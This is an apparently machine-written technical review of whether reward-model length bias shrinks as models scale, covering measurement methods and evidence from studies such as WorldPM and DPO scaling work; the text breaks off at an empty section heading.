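# Does reward model length bias shrink as reward models grow?

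## What length bias in a reward model is and how it is measured

A reward model is a language model trained to score responses as human raters would. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which developers use to train chatbots or to pick the best of several answers. Many reward models have a length bias, meaning they score longer responses higher than their content deserves. Chatbots trained to score well on such a model tend to become wordy.

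Researchers disagree about whether length bias shrinks as reward models gain parameters. Some argue that it does, because a larger model can detect correctness and relevance and so relies less on length, which is easier to detect. Others argue that the bias remains, because raters themselves favour longer responses and a larger model reproduces their choices at least as faithfully. A third view is that the bias depends mainly on the training data, and less on model size. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, since the same reward model can appear biased toward long responses on one measure and against them on another.

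### How a reward model gets its numbers

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets whose labels come from different sources. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum determine which response is chosen. RLCD is a synthetic dataset in which a language model wrote the rejected response under instructions such as to be unhelpful.

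To build a reward model, the developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a linear layer. This new layer turns the model's internal state at the final token into a single score, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x.

The labels say which response won and nothing about what either score should be. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. It sets the probability that raters prefer response A to response B at

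P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if one point below. The model can lower its loss by using any property that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses. Length is such a property wherever raters choose the longer response more than half the time, and a model can learn to use it with very little training.

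The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. This is a problem for one of the common measures of length bias.

Developers put the finished reward model to work in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy toward responses that score well. The quantity to maximize is the average of

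r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term is a penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

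Best-of-N requires no further training. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew 256 candidates per prompt. With that many candidates, even a slight bias toward length can decide which response is returned.

### Correlation, bias and what counts as growth

Length correlation is the statistical association between a reward model's scores and response length, whatever its cause. Length bias is a difference in score that length itself causes when the quality of the content stays fixed. The bias can favor longer or shorter responses.

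Longer answers are sometimes better, so a reward model that scores them higher isn't necessarily biased. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be a legitimate thing to reward, since a longer answer can carry more information. Shen and colleagues plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their lengths and took the upward slope as a departure from what people want. The plot alone can't establish that, because either of two causes would produce the same slope. In their own causal diagram, length is tied to the features that raters care about, and annotators may also prefer longer text for its own sake.

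The label length preference is how often, or how strongly, the training labels favour the longer response. Excess length dependence is the part of the reward model's dependence on length that the labels don't justify.

A reward model can grow in parameters, in the number of preference pairs it trains on, or in the quality of the pretrained language model it is built on, and a new release often improves on all three at once. Wang and colleagues separated the first two. They trained reward models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, with the same learning rate and batch size throughout, and tested them during training, so readers can compare sizes at a fixed amount of data or follow one size as the data grows. Even a same-recipe comparison, with identical data and method at every size, can't separate parameter count from base model quality,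 because a 72-billion-parameter language model is already better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one before training on any preference pairs.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem. Its five reward models include three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which share a training pipeline. Two of those three have 8 billion parameters but start from different pretrained models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, so parameter count can't explain a difference between them.

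### Always choosing the longer response

The simplest measure needs no reward model at all. It is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response:

accuracy = pairs whose chosen response is longer / all pairs.

A result of 50% means that the labels favor neither longer nor shorter responses. Singhal and colleagues got 55.7% on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. These figures also serve as a baseline for trained reward models. The standard WebGPT reward model, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, agreed with the labels 61.5% of the time, 5.8 points more often than counting words did.

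This percentage measures length preference in the labels, not in the reward model trained on them. WebGPT has the weakest label length preference of the three datasets, yet the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation between score and length. The percentage also does not distinguish raters who like long answers from raters who like good answers that happen to be long.

### Correlating score with length

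Most studies report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's version is

ρ = cov(r, L) / (sd(r) · sd(L)),

the covariance of score and length divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks, which stops one enormous response from dominating the result. Length itself may mean tokens, words or characters, depending on the study.

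The choice of which responses to include in the calculation causes more confusion. A pooled correlation mixes responses to many different prompts. A within-prompt correlation is ρ computed across several responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a question about a date draws answers of 50 and 60 words, which score 1.0 and 0.9, and a request for an essay draws answers of 500 and 600 words, which score 3.0 and 2.9. The longer answer scores lower within each prompt, but the pooled correlation across all four answers is 0.98.

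The pooled correlation is affected by some prompts calling for longer answers and by score differences between prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not constrain. Neither affects best-of-N, because every candidate answers the same prompt. Fein and colleagues show that the pooled and within-prompt correlations can diverge. They tested a length correction by Huang and colleagues on 512 prompts with 64 candidates each. Averaged over five reward models, the correction cut the absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a slight bias toward long responses became a stronger bias toward short ones.

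The within-prompt correlation is the better guide to which responses a reward model will select. Singhal and colleagues measured it with eight responses per prompt and found 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. However, an unbiased reward model will also show a positive correlation if a policy's longer responses to a prompt tend to be its better ones, and the value could change if a different policy answered the same prompts.

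### The phi coefficient, with 100 pairs

Preference data consist of choices between two responses, which suits a coefficient for yes-or-no variables. Wang and colleagues use phi (φ), which is Pearson's correlation applied to two such variables. Here the first is "the model prefers A" and the second is "A is longer":

φ = (n₁₁ · n₀₀ − n₁₀ · n₀₁) / √(product of the four row and column totals).

In this formula, n₁₁ counts the cases where both statements are true, n₀₀ those where both are false, n₁₀ those where only the first is true, and n₀₁ those where only the second is true. Applying the same formula to the raters' choices instead of the model's gives the label length preference on the same scale.

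Take 100 pairs. Raters choose the longer response in 60 of them, and a reward model prefers the longer response in 75. To keep the order of the two responses from affecting the result, enter every pair twice, once with each response as A. That makes 200 entries:

| | A is longer | B is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose A | 60 | 40 |
| Raters choose B | 40 | 60 |
| Model prefers A | 75 | 25 |
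| Model prefers B | 25 | 75 |

Every row and column total is 100. For the raters, φ = (60 · 60 − 40 · 40) / 10,000 = 0.20. For the model, φ = (75 · 75 − 25 · 25) / 10,000 = 0.50. The gap of 0.30 is only a first estimate of excess length dependence, because even a correct predictor can correlate with length more than its labels do.

With balanced ordering, the formula reduces to twice the share of comparisons in which the longer response is chosen, minus one. On that scale, the labels' preference for longer responses in Singhal and colleagues' datasets is about 0.11 for WebGPT, 0.19 for Stack and 0.26 for RLCD.

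Phi ignores the size of differences in length and score. A response that is ten words longer counts the same as one that is 500 words longer, and a narrow win on score counts the same as a wide one. A model that guesses at random has a phi of zero and so appears perfectly unbiased. Phi is also a poor guide to how often the model is right. In the example, a model that prefers the longer response 75 times could agree with the raters on as few as 35 of the 100 pairs or as many as 85, with a phi of 0.50 in both cases.

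### Accuracy when the better response is longer, and when it is shorter

Splitting the test pairs recovers some of what phi loses. One group holds the pairs whose chosen response is longer, the other those whose chosen response is shorter, and each gets its own accuracy:

gap = accuracy (chosen longer) − accuracy (chosen shorter).

In the 100-pair example, the model that agrees with raters on 85 pairs is right on all 60 where they chose the longer response and on 25 of the 40 (62.5%) where they chose the shorter one. A model that picked the longer response 75% of the time in both groups would have the same phi, but it would be right on 75% of the first group and 25% of the second.

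Wang and colleagues found a wide gap of this kind very early in training, with 82% accuracy on the pairs whose chosen response was longer and 57% on the others. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, made the same split on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. FsfairX, which they list at 7 billion parameters, scored 95.1% when the preferred response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. GRM, with 2 billion parameters, scored 89.9% and 89.3%, and INF, with 70 billion, scored 96.7% and 95.7%. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion model than in the 7-billion one, but it was smallest in the 2-billion model. Because the three models come from different training recipes, these results are not firm evidence for or against an effect of size.

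Comparing accuracy on pairs where the shorter response is better with accuracy on pairs where the longer one is better can mislead, because the two groups contain different prompts and responses, and one group may be harder. If the pairs where the shorter response is better include more subtle errors, a reward model with no length bias will do worse on them. Some benchmarks address this by varying correctness and style independently.

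### Changing the length and scoring again

All the measures so far observe responses as they come. A length-edit test intervenes: it rewrites a response to be longer or shorter, keeps the substance, and compares the scores. In the language of causal inference, the target is the average treatment effect,

effect = average of [r(x, long version) − r(x, short version)],

where the two versions differ in length and nothing else. This comes closest to the definition of length bias. It is also the hardest to carry out, because nobody can produce two versions that differ in nothing else.

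Math problems make it possible to vary length while holding at least correctness fixed. Fein and colleagues took grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and had a language model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. They measured length bias as the change in that rate when the long version replaced the short one.

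The accuracy of an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small pretrained model, rose from chance (49.5%) to 83.7% when the right answer became the long one. Accuracy fell for all four newer models. A model from the Allen Institute for AI dropped from 81.2% to 56.2%, so on many problems the extra words were enough to make a wrong answer win. The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters lost 7.5 points (Llama base) and 13.9 points (Qwen base), which suggests that the pretrained model matters even when parameter count and pipeline match.

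The Allen Institute model also shows how badly a pooled correlation can mislead. The model penalizes padding on mathematics problems, but on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, its scores had a pooled Spearman correlation of 0.369 with length, which most readers would take for a preference for long responses. The two results come from different texts, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the correlation alone doesn't show the penalty.

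Edit tests can also mislead, because a rewriter changes more than it was asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give an example unrelated to length. They took a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos, and asked GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. They then had the rewritten review changed to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because the rewriter had removed the typos from both.

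This double rewrite is their general remedy. To measure length bias, they shorten a long response, lengthen the result again, and compare those two texts, not the original. They tested the method on a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length, using film reviews selected so that the long ones were increasingly positive. A plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while the single rewrite's estimate drifted below zero and the double rewrite's stayed near zero.

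On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation, but the evidence doesn't support going that far, because the mathematics test found a significant length effect in all five of its reward models with correctness held fixed. In that test, though, only the long solution had been rewritten, and the prompt asked for extra explanation and context as well as extra words. Some of the measured effect could come from the added explanation and context.

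The proof for the double rewrite assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and that their effect on the score is additive with that of the attribute under study. The first assumption is more plausible for typos than for length, because a model asked to lengthen a text usually adds explanation, while one asked to shorten a text has to leave something out.

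## The case that larger reward models depend less on length

Detecting that a proof fails or that a function won't run takes far more knowledge than detecting length. The argument that larger reward models depend less on length builds on this difference, and it has three premises:

1. Length predicts which response raters choose, but only weakly.
2. A reward model with few parameters or little training data detects few other properties reliably, so length decides many of its choices.
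3. A reward model with more parameters or more data learns to detect properties such as correctness and relevance, which also explain the pairs where raters chose the shorter response. Length then decides fewer of its choices.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Always picking the longer response was right on 56% to 63% of the pairs in the datasets Singhal and colleagues used. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies from 2020 to 2026 that found a correlation between reward and length independent of content quality, and it attributes the correlation to the chosen response more often being the longer one. It also cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues (2025), who weakened the link between reward and length by balancing lengths in the training data and by giving length a separate output in the model. Both methods lowered accuracy on preference pairs, and the failure rate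 more than doubled on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. A reward model that ignores length therefore loses some information about the labels.

### How better detection reduces the role of length

A small calculation illustrates the second and third premises. Suppose raters chose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and a reward model can use two clues, length and a rough estimate of which response is correct. Suppose also that the estimate matches the raters' choice equally often whether they chose the longer or the shorter response. The score difference that best fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry formula is then the sum of two terms. The longer response gets a bonus of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, and the response estimated to be correct gets a bonus of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in which the estimate matches the raters' choice.

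| | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness clue matches raters (p) | 55% | 80% |
| Bonus for seeming correct | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Bonus for being longer | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Pairs in which the model prefers the longer response | 100 | 56 |
| Phi between preference and length | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy when raters chose the longer response | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the shorter response | 0% | 80% |

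In the weak detector, the length bonus always outweighs the correctness bonus, so the model prefers the longer response in every pair, although raters did so in only 60. In the strong detector, the correctness bonus always outweighs the length bonus. Real reward models combine many clues of different strengths, so phi should fall gradually as detection improves. The length bonus is 0.41 in both columns, so phi can fall even if the preference for length doesn't weaken.

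The argument then depends on whether extra parameters make clues other than length more reliable. Singhal and colleagues, who worked mostly with 7-billion-parameter models, wrote that larger reward models might perform much better and so rely less on length. To check, they trained reward models on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Accuracy rose only marginally, and they concluded that scale wasn't the main bottleneck on their datasets. The check measured only accuracy and less than doubled the model's size, so it leaves open what happens at 70 billion parameters. But it does show that a moderately larger model can fail to bring the accuracy gain the argument needs.

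### Parallel results from image classifiers

Image classification researchers have studied the same question for longer. They usually measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the test subgroup the model handles worst. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset, most photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, and the hard subgroups are the birds on the wrong background. The background corresponds to response length, and the birds on the wrong background to pairs whose better response is shorter.

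*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) compared models of different sizes under ordinary training, which minimizes average loss and uses no information about subgroups. Larger models never did worse on the worst group. Pretrained models sometimes improved with size, while models trained from scratch held steady. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) also found that worst-group accuracy rose with capacity and with the amount of pretraining data. Pretraining one vision transformer on the larger ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised its worst-group accuracy by 6%. Reward models start from pretrained language models, so they resemble the networks that improved.

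An older result suggests that larger models can rely more on spurious correlations. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) varied model size by raising the number of random features from 1 to 10,000. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 features misclassified 26.6% of the worst group. Models large enough to fit every training example misclassified at least 42.4% of it, even though larger models had lower average error. If a model fits all the exceptions in its training data but still fails on new ones, it has probably memorized them without finding a feature that explains them.

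A large reward model could do the same if it trained repeatedly on a small preference dataset. The objection is weaker when the model sees each pair only once, because memorizing a pair then doesn't help it later in training. In the largest study of size and length in reward models, the models saw each pair only once.

### WorldPM, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the WorldPM family of reward models on about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange. To choose between StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each and tested it on benchmarks drawn from other sources. The StackExchange model did best on all of them.

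Each pair consists of two replies to the same post, and the reply with more net votes counts as chosen. Net votes are upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the person who asked accepted the reply. Each model started as a Qwen2.5 language model and was trained on one pass through the data.

Longer replies on StackExchange tend to receive more votes. Wang and colleagues consider this natural, since a long reply usually takes more effort to write and may be better as a result.

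On validation pairs from the same forum, they computed the correlation (phi) between each model's preferences and two stylistic features: which reply was longer and which had more Markdown formatting. Early in training, the models relied heavily on both. Phi then tended to fall as the training data grew, and it tended to be lower in larger models. Accuracy on the same pairs rose with more training data and larger models. Both the votes and the models' preferences correlated more strongly with length than with formatting.

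Phi nevertheless stayed higher for the models than for the voters. Wang and colleagues plot the values as curves and give no table by size, so their study can support a claim about the direction of the change but not about its amount, such as the drop in phi per tenfold increase in parameters. They explain the early excess by saying that a model with insufficient training or limited ability prioritizes surface features that are easy to discern. This explanation is the second premise of the argument.

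The remaining excess of a model's phi over the voters' means that the model wrongly prefers the longer reply in more pairs than it wrongly prefers the shorter one. The accuracies from very early in training, 82% when the chosen reply was longer and 57% when it was shorter, fit this pattern. Suppose voters chose the longer reply in 60 of 100 pairs, close to the 59.6% in the Stack dataset of Singhal and colleagues. The model would then prefer the longer reply in about 66 pairs, giving it a phi of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the voters.

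During training, accuracy on the chosen-longer pairs stayed about the same, while accuracy on the chosen-shorter pairs grew with the logarithm of the training volume, so each doubling of the data added a similar number of points. On the assumed 60–40 split, accuracy on the chosen-shorter pairs would have to reach 73% before the errors balanced and the excess disappeared. Wang and colleagues infer that the model first learns the majority pattern and then has to find representations that fit both groups to lower its loss further, as the third premise also claims. But this evidence comes from increasing the data. Showing that adding parameters has the same effect would require the same curves at several model sizes.

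HelpSteer2 provides a test on data from outside the forum, with trained annotators' ratings of responses on five qualities. As training progressed, the WorldPM models got worse at predicting which response had the higher rating for verbosity and for complexity, two qualities closely tied to length. This is what should happen if the models' scores gradually stop tracking length.

### Larger models detected more errors

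The argument also depends on larger models being better at detecting substance, and this is where Wang and colleagues found the clearest effect of size. They tested the models on six sets of coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following problems with verifiable answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalize to any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on harder sets such as GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six as training data grew.

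Models of every size improved with more data on three adversarial test sets, where the rejected response is well written but contains an error, drifts off topic or leaves something out. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may score polished but faulty answers too highly because they were trained on too little data. That makes data at least as plausible an explanation as model size.

Tests of correctness can also favour a reward model that prefers short answers. In MBPP-Plus, a coding test set, the correct answers from Claude 3 Haiku were often the shorter ones, with a phi correlation of −0.62 between correctness and length. For the other three models that supplied answers, phi was between −0.13 and +0.05. Wang and colleagues removed the Haiku answers before testing.

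### Why the gap under style control widened

The WorldPM models did not improve with more data on tests that use people's or GPT-4's overall preferences as labels. Wang and colleagues suspected that the raters in these tests favoured long and heavily formatted responses more than the models did. To test this, they added a correction for style to each model's score difference:

R = α · D + β · Z

D is the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses. Z holds the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The weights α and β come from fitting R to the test labels with the loss used to train reward models. Setting β to zero gives the uncontrolled result.

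The correction changed the results little on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines, but considerably on GPT-4's labels and on crowdsourced votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The gap between corrected and uncorrected results widened with model size and training data. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter model except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind.

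The widening gap here is a sign of shrinking bias, though it may look like the reverse. If raters reward length and the model does so less and less, the correction has to add more of the missing preference for length. On test sets with objectively correct answers, where labels don't depend on a rater's taste, the gap stayed constant or narrowed as training data grew. Both patterns would follow if the models became less dependent on style.

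The result also qualifies the finding that phi stayed higher for the models than for the voters, who came from StackExchange. Compared with Chatbot Arena visitors or GPT-4, the same models seem to have given too little weight to style. Whether a reward model depends too much on length can therefore change with the raters used as the standard.

### Choosing among 256 responses

Wang and colleagues used best-of-N selection to directly compare WorldPM models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each prompt in two chatbot benchmarks, Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard. WorldPM models of both sizes, saved at different points in training, then picked one response per prompt.

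The average length of the selected responses gradually decreased over training on both benchmarks, and the 72-billion-parameter model selected shorter responses than the 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison between the two models is stronger evidence than a pooled correlation, because both chose from the same answers to each prompt. But it doesn't establish that the larger model is unbiased, since that model could have a weaker preference for length, no preference, or a bias toward brevity.

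On Arena Hard, the responses selected by the 72-billion-parameter model won clearly more often than those selected by the 7-billion one, with or without style control. However, Arena Hard instructs its language-model judge to value concise answers, so a reward model that picked short answers for the wrong reasons would also score somewhat higher. Alpaca Eval has no such instruction. Its uncontrolled scores followed length so closely that the two model sizes were hard to tell apart, and the larger model's advantage appeared only after controlling for length. That advantage is harder to attribute to a judge's preference for short answers.

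### One forum and one model family

All the WorldPM training data came from StackExchange, whose moderators filter out replies with little content. Separate models trained on the mathematics board, the programming board and the remaining boards performed about equally well, so subject matter seems to make little difference. But all three sets of data reflect the same site's voting system and norms, and a chatbot company's paid annotators may reward length for other reasons.

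A second set of experiments in the same study partly answers this concern. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on three conventional preference datasets, without the forum data: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). They report accuracy on the adversarial test sets with and without the style correction. The difference between the two, in percentage points, is the amount of accuracy that the correction recovers:

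| Training data | RewardBench Chat-Hard, 7B | RewardBench Chat-Hard, 72B | RM-Bench chat, 7B | RM-Bench chat, 72B | OffsetBias, 7B | OffsetBias, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 3.5 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 16.0 | 8.9 | 22.9 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| RLHFlow | 15.5 | 10.1 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 4.7 |

The correction recovered less accuracy for the larger model in all nine comparisons. The difference was largest on RM-Bench's chat questions, where the rejected response contains an inserted factual error. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 got 51.9% of these right without the correction, barely better than chance, and 78.3% with it. The 72-billion-parameter model went from 77.5% to 81.0%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training from WorldPM models instead of ordinary language models, the correction again recovered less at 72 billion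 parameters in eight of nine comparisons. In the exception, RLHFlow tested on OffsetBias, the gains at the two sizes differed by only 0.4 points.

These numerical comparisons between models built with the same recipe extend the WorldPM result to three more datasets, but they measure length dependence only indirectly. The correction covers formatting as well as length and is fitted to the test labels, so it can raise accuracy wherever style happens to predict the right answer in the test set. It can add less accuracy when a model already gets most pairs right. The larger model's smaller gaps could therefore come entirely from better error detection, even if it gives length the same weight as the smaller model does. That would still be an improvement for someone choosing a reward model to catch faulty answers.

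All the starting models here belong to one family, Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size but tested alternatives only at 7 billion parameters, where results were stable from 1e-6 to 1e-5. If the shared rate suits some sizes better than others, part of the difference between sizes could come from how well training went.

### Length and the implicit rewards of Pythia models

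Evidence from another model family comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a mathematical property of the RLHF objective. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

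π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model, the one that training starts from. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO substitutes the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly, so every policy trained this way defines an implicit reward. A response gets a high reward if the trained policy assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does.

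Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They first trained each model to write summaries, then made one pass through the pairs. They used the same recipe at each size, with seven values of β to vary the KL budget, which is how far the policy may move from the reference model.

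To measure length dependence, each trained model wrote summaries for held-out prompts, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted a regression of the log-ratio on summary length:

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = γ · length(y) + error.

They did this for every size and for several points in training, and plotted R², the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. R² was higher in the smaller models, and the difference was clearest between the 1-billion-parameter model and the other two. It was also higher at every size when the KL budget was small. Like Wang and colleagues, they give the values only in a chart.

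Their hypothesis, which would explain both findings, is that a policy with limited capacity, whether from few parameters or a tight KL budget, extrapolates more strongly from simple features, and length is the simplest one available. This is close to the second premise of the capacity argument, and it came from a different model family, kind of data and training method. However, the range of sizes is narrow, and the largest models are only about as big as the smallest reward models in common use.

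### Why an implicit reward tends to grow with length

Nothing forces the score of an ordinary reward model to grow with length. An implicit reward is different. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ log [π(token) / π_ref(token)].

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this makes DPO depend on length beyond any preference in the labels. Training overestimates how much better the chosen response is when it is much longer than the rejected one, because its sum has more terms, and underestimates the difference when it is shorter. They consider the problem specific to DPO because explicit reward models return a single value.

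The Pythia experiment makes this worse because each model scored its own summaries. The log-ratio, averaged over text that the policy writes, is the KL divergence from the reference model, and the expected contribution of each further token is zero or more. Longer summaries will therefore tend to have higher log-ratios even if the policy has no preference for length.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose summaries average 40 tokens with a standard deviation of 10, and each token's contribution is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The mean of that distribution must then be s²/2. Length accounts for about 2% of the variation in the log-ratio if s is 0.2, 9% if s is 0.4 and 38% if s is 1. A wider spread of lengths also increases this share. With s at 0.4, raising the standard deviation of length from 10 tokens to 20 increases it from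 9% to 29%.

Both influences could differ between the Pythia models. Rafailov and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did under the same constraints. At equal β, this alone could raise its R². The 1-billion-parameter model may also have written summaries of more varied length, which would raise R² even if the dependence per token were the same. Having all three models score one fixed set of summaries would remove the difference in the texts.

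However, the arithmetic can't explain why Rafailov and colleagues found higher R² under tight KL budgets, because in the calculation R² rises as a policy moves further from its reference model. Their own explanation fits that finding better. A policy that can change only a little may change the length of its responses first, and length then accounts for most of the change. The result for the KL budget is therefore harder to dismiss as an artifact than the result for model size.

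*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the study that Rafailov and colleagues were extending, shows that the correlation between implicit reward and length depends heavily on which texts are scored. The correlation was little or none on answers from the preference dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on answers the policy had written. The study attributes the difference to the policy's answers lying outside the training distribution. Another possible explanation is that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token's expected contribution is guaranteed to be zero or more only on text from the policy itself.

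The effect matters in practice when developers use implicit rewards to label new data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a policy's implicit reward to rank the policy's own responses and form pairs for another round of training. The winning responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. A penalty proportional to length, tuned to reduce this difference, brought it to −21 characters.

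### Other results by model size

Two other studies from 2024 report results by model size that aren't replications of the Pythia finding but could be mistaken for them. *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports a "length correlation" of −0.114 for a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model and 0.198 for a 35-billion-parameter one. Each data point is a model at one stage of training, and the correlation is between the average log-likelihood it gives to the better responses in a validation set and the average length of the responses it writes. The likelihoods aren't divided by those of a reference model, so they aren't implicit rewards. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero (p = 0.27 and p = 0.17), and neither is evidence that larger reward models depend more or less on length.

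*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured the win rates of TÜLU 2 open chatbots with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. It used Alpaca Eval and AdapAlpaca, a variant that compares answers of similar length. From the smallest model to the largest, DPO raised the win rate by 4.73, 6.47 and 8.33 points on Alpaca Eval and by 3.20, 5.10 and 6.96 points on AdapAlpaca. Matching for length removed about a third of the gain at 7 billion parameters and about a sixth at 70 billion.

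The falling share is consistent with the capacity argument, but the amount removed hardly changed, from 1.5 points in the smallest model to 1.4 in the two larger ones. The share fell because the larger models gained more from everything else, while length added about the same to the win rate at each size. These figures also come from a judge with its own length preference rating the chatbots' answers, not from measurements of the implicit rewards.

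## The case that size leaves the length preference in place

In the calculation with a weak and a strong detector of correctness, both reward models gave the longer response the same bonus, 0.41. The argument that size leaves the length preference in place starts from this result. If raters chose the longer response more often than not, a reward model of any size can lower its loss by favouring length.

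The Bradley-Terry loss shows how large the advantage is. A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on every pair. If the longer response wins a share p of the pairs, a model that detects only length does best by giving the longer response a bonus of ln(p/(1 − p)). Its average loss is then

loss = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p).

When p is 0.60, the loss is 0.673. The reduction of 0.020 is small, but it is the same for a 1-billion-parameter model as for a 70-billion-parameter one.

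A larger model would drop the bonus only if it learned to detect something that made length redundant for predicting raters' choices. Whether it can depends on why raters chose the longer response. Suppose the longer response is the better one in 65 of 100 pairs, and raters pick the better response 80% of the time, whatever its length. They will then choose the longer response in 59 pairs. A model that can't detect quality gives the longer response a bonus of ln(59/41) = 0.36, while a model that detects it perfectly gives no bonus, because length doesn't help predict the raters' choice once quality is accounted for.

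If raters like length for its own sake, the reward model will keep favoring longer responses however well it judges quality, because it is trained to predict what raters prefer. The argument that the bias persists is strong in this second case and weak in the first, and real labels probably mix the two.

The argument is also compatible with the falling phi of the WorldPM models, because phi can fall while the bonus stays the same. A more direct test compares texts of different lengths whose relative quality people have judged.

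### Edited summaries at two model sizes

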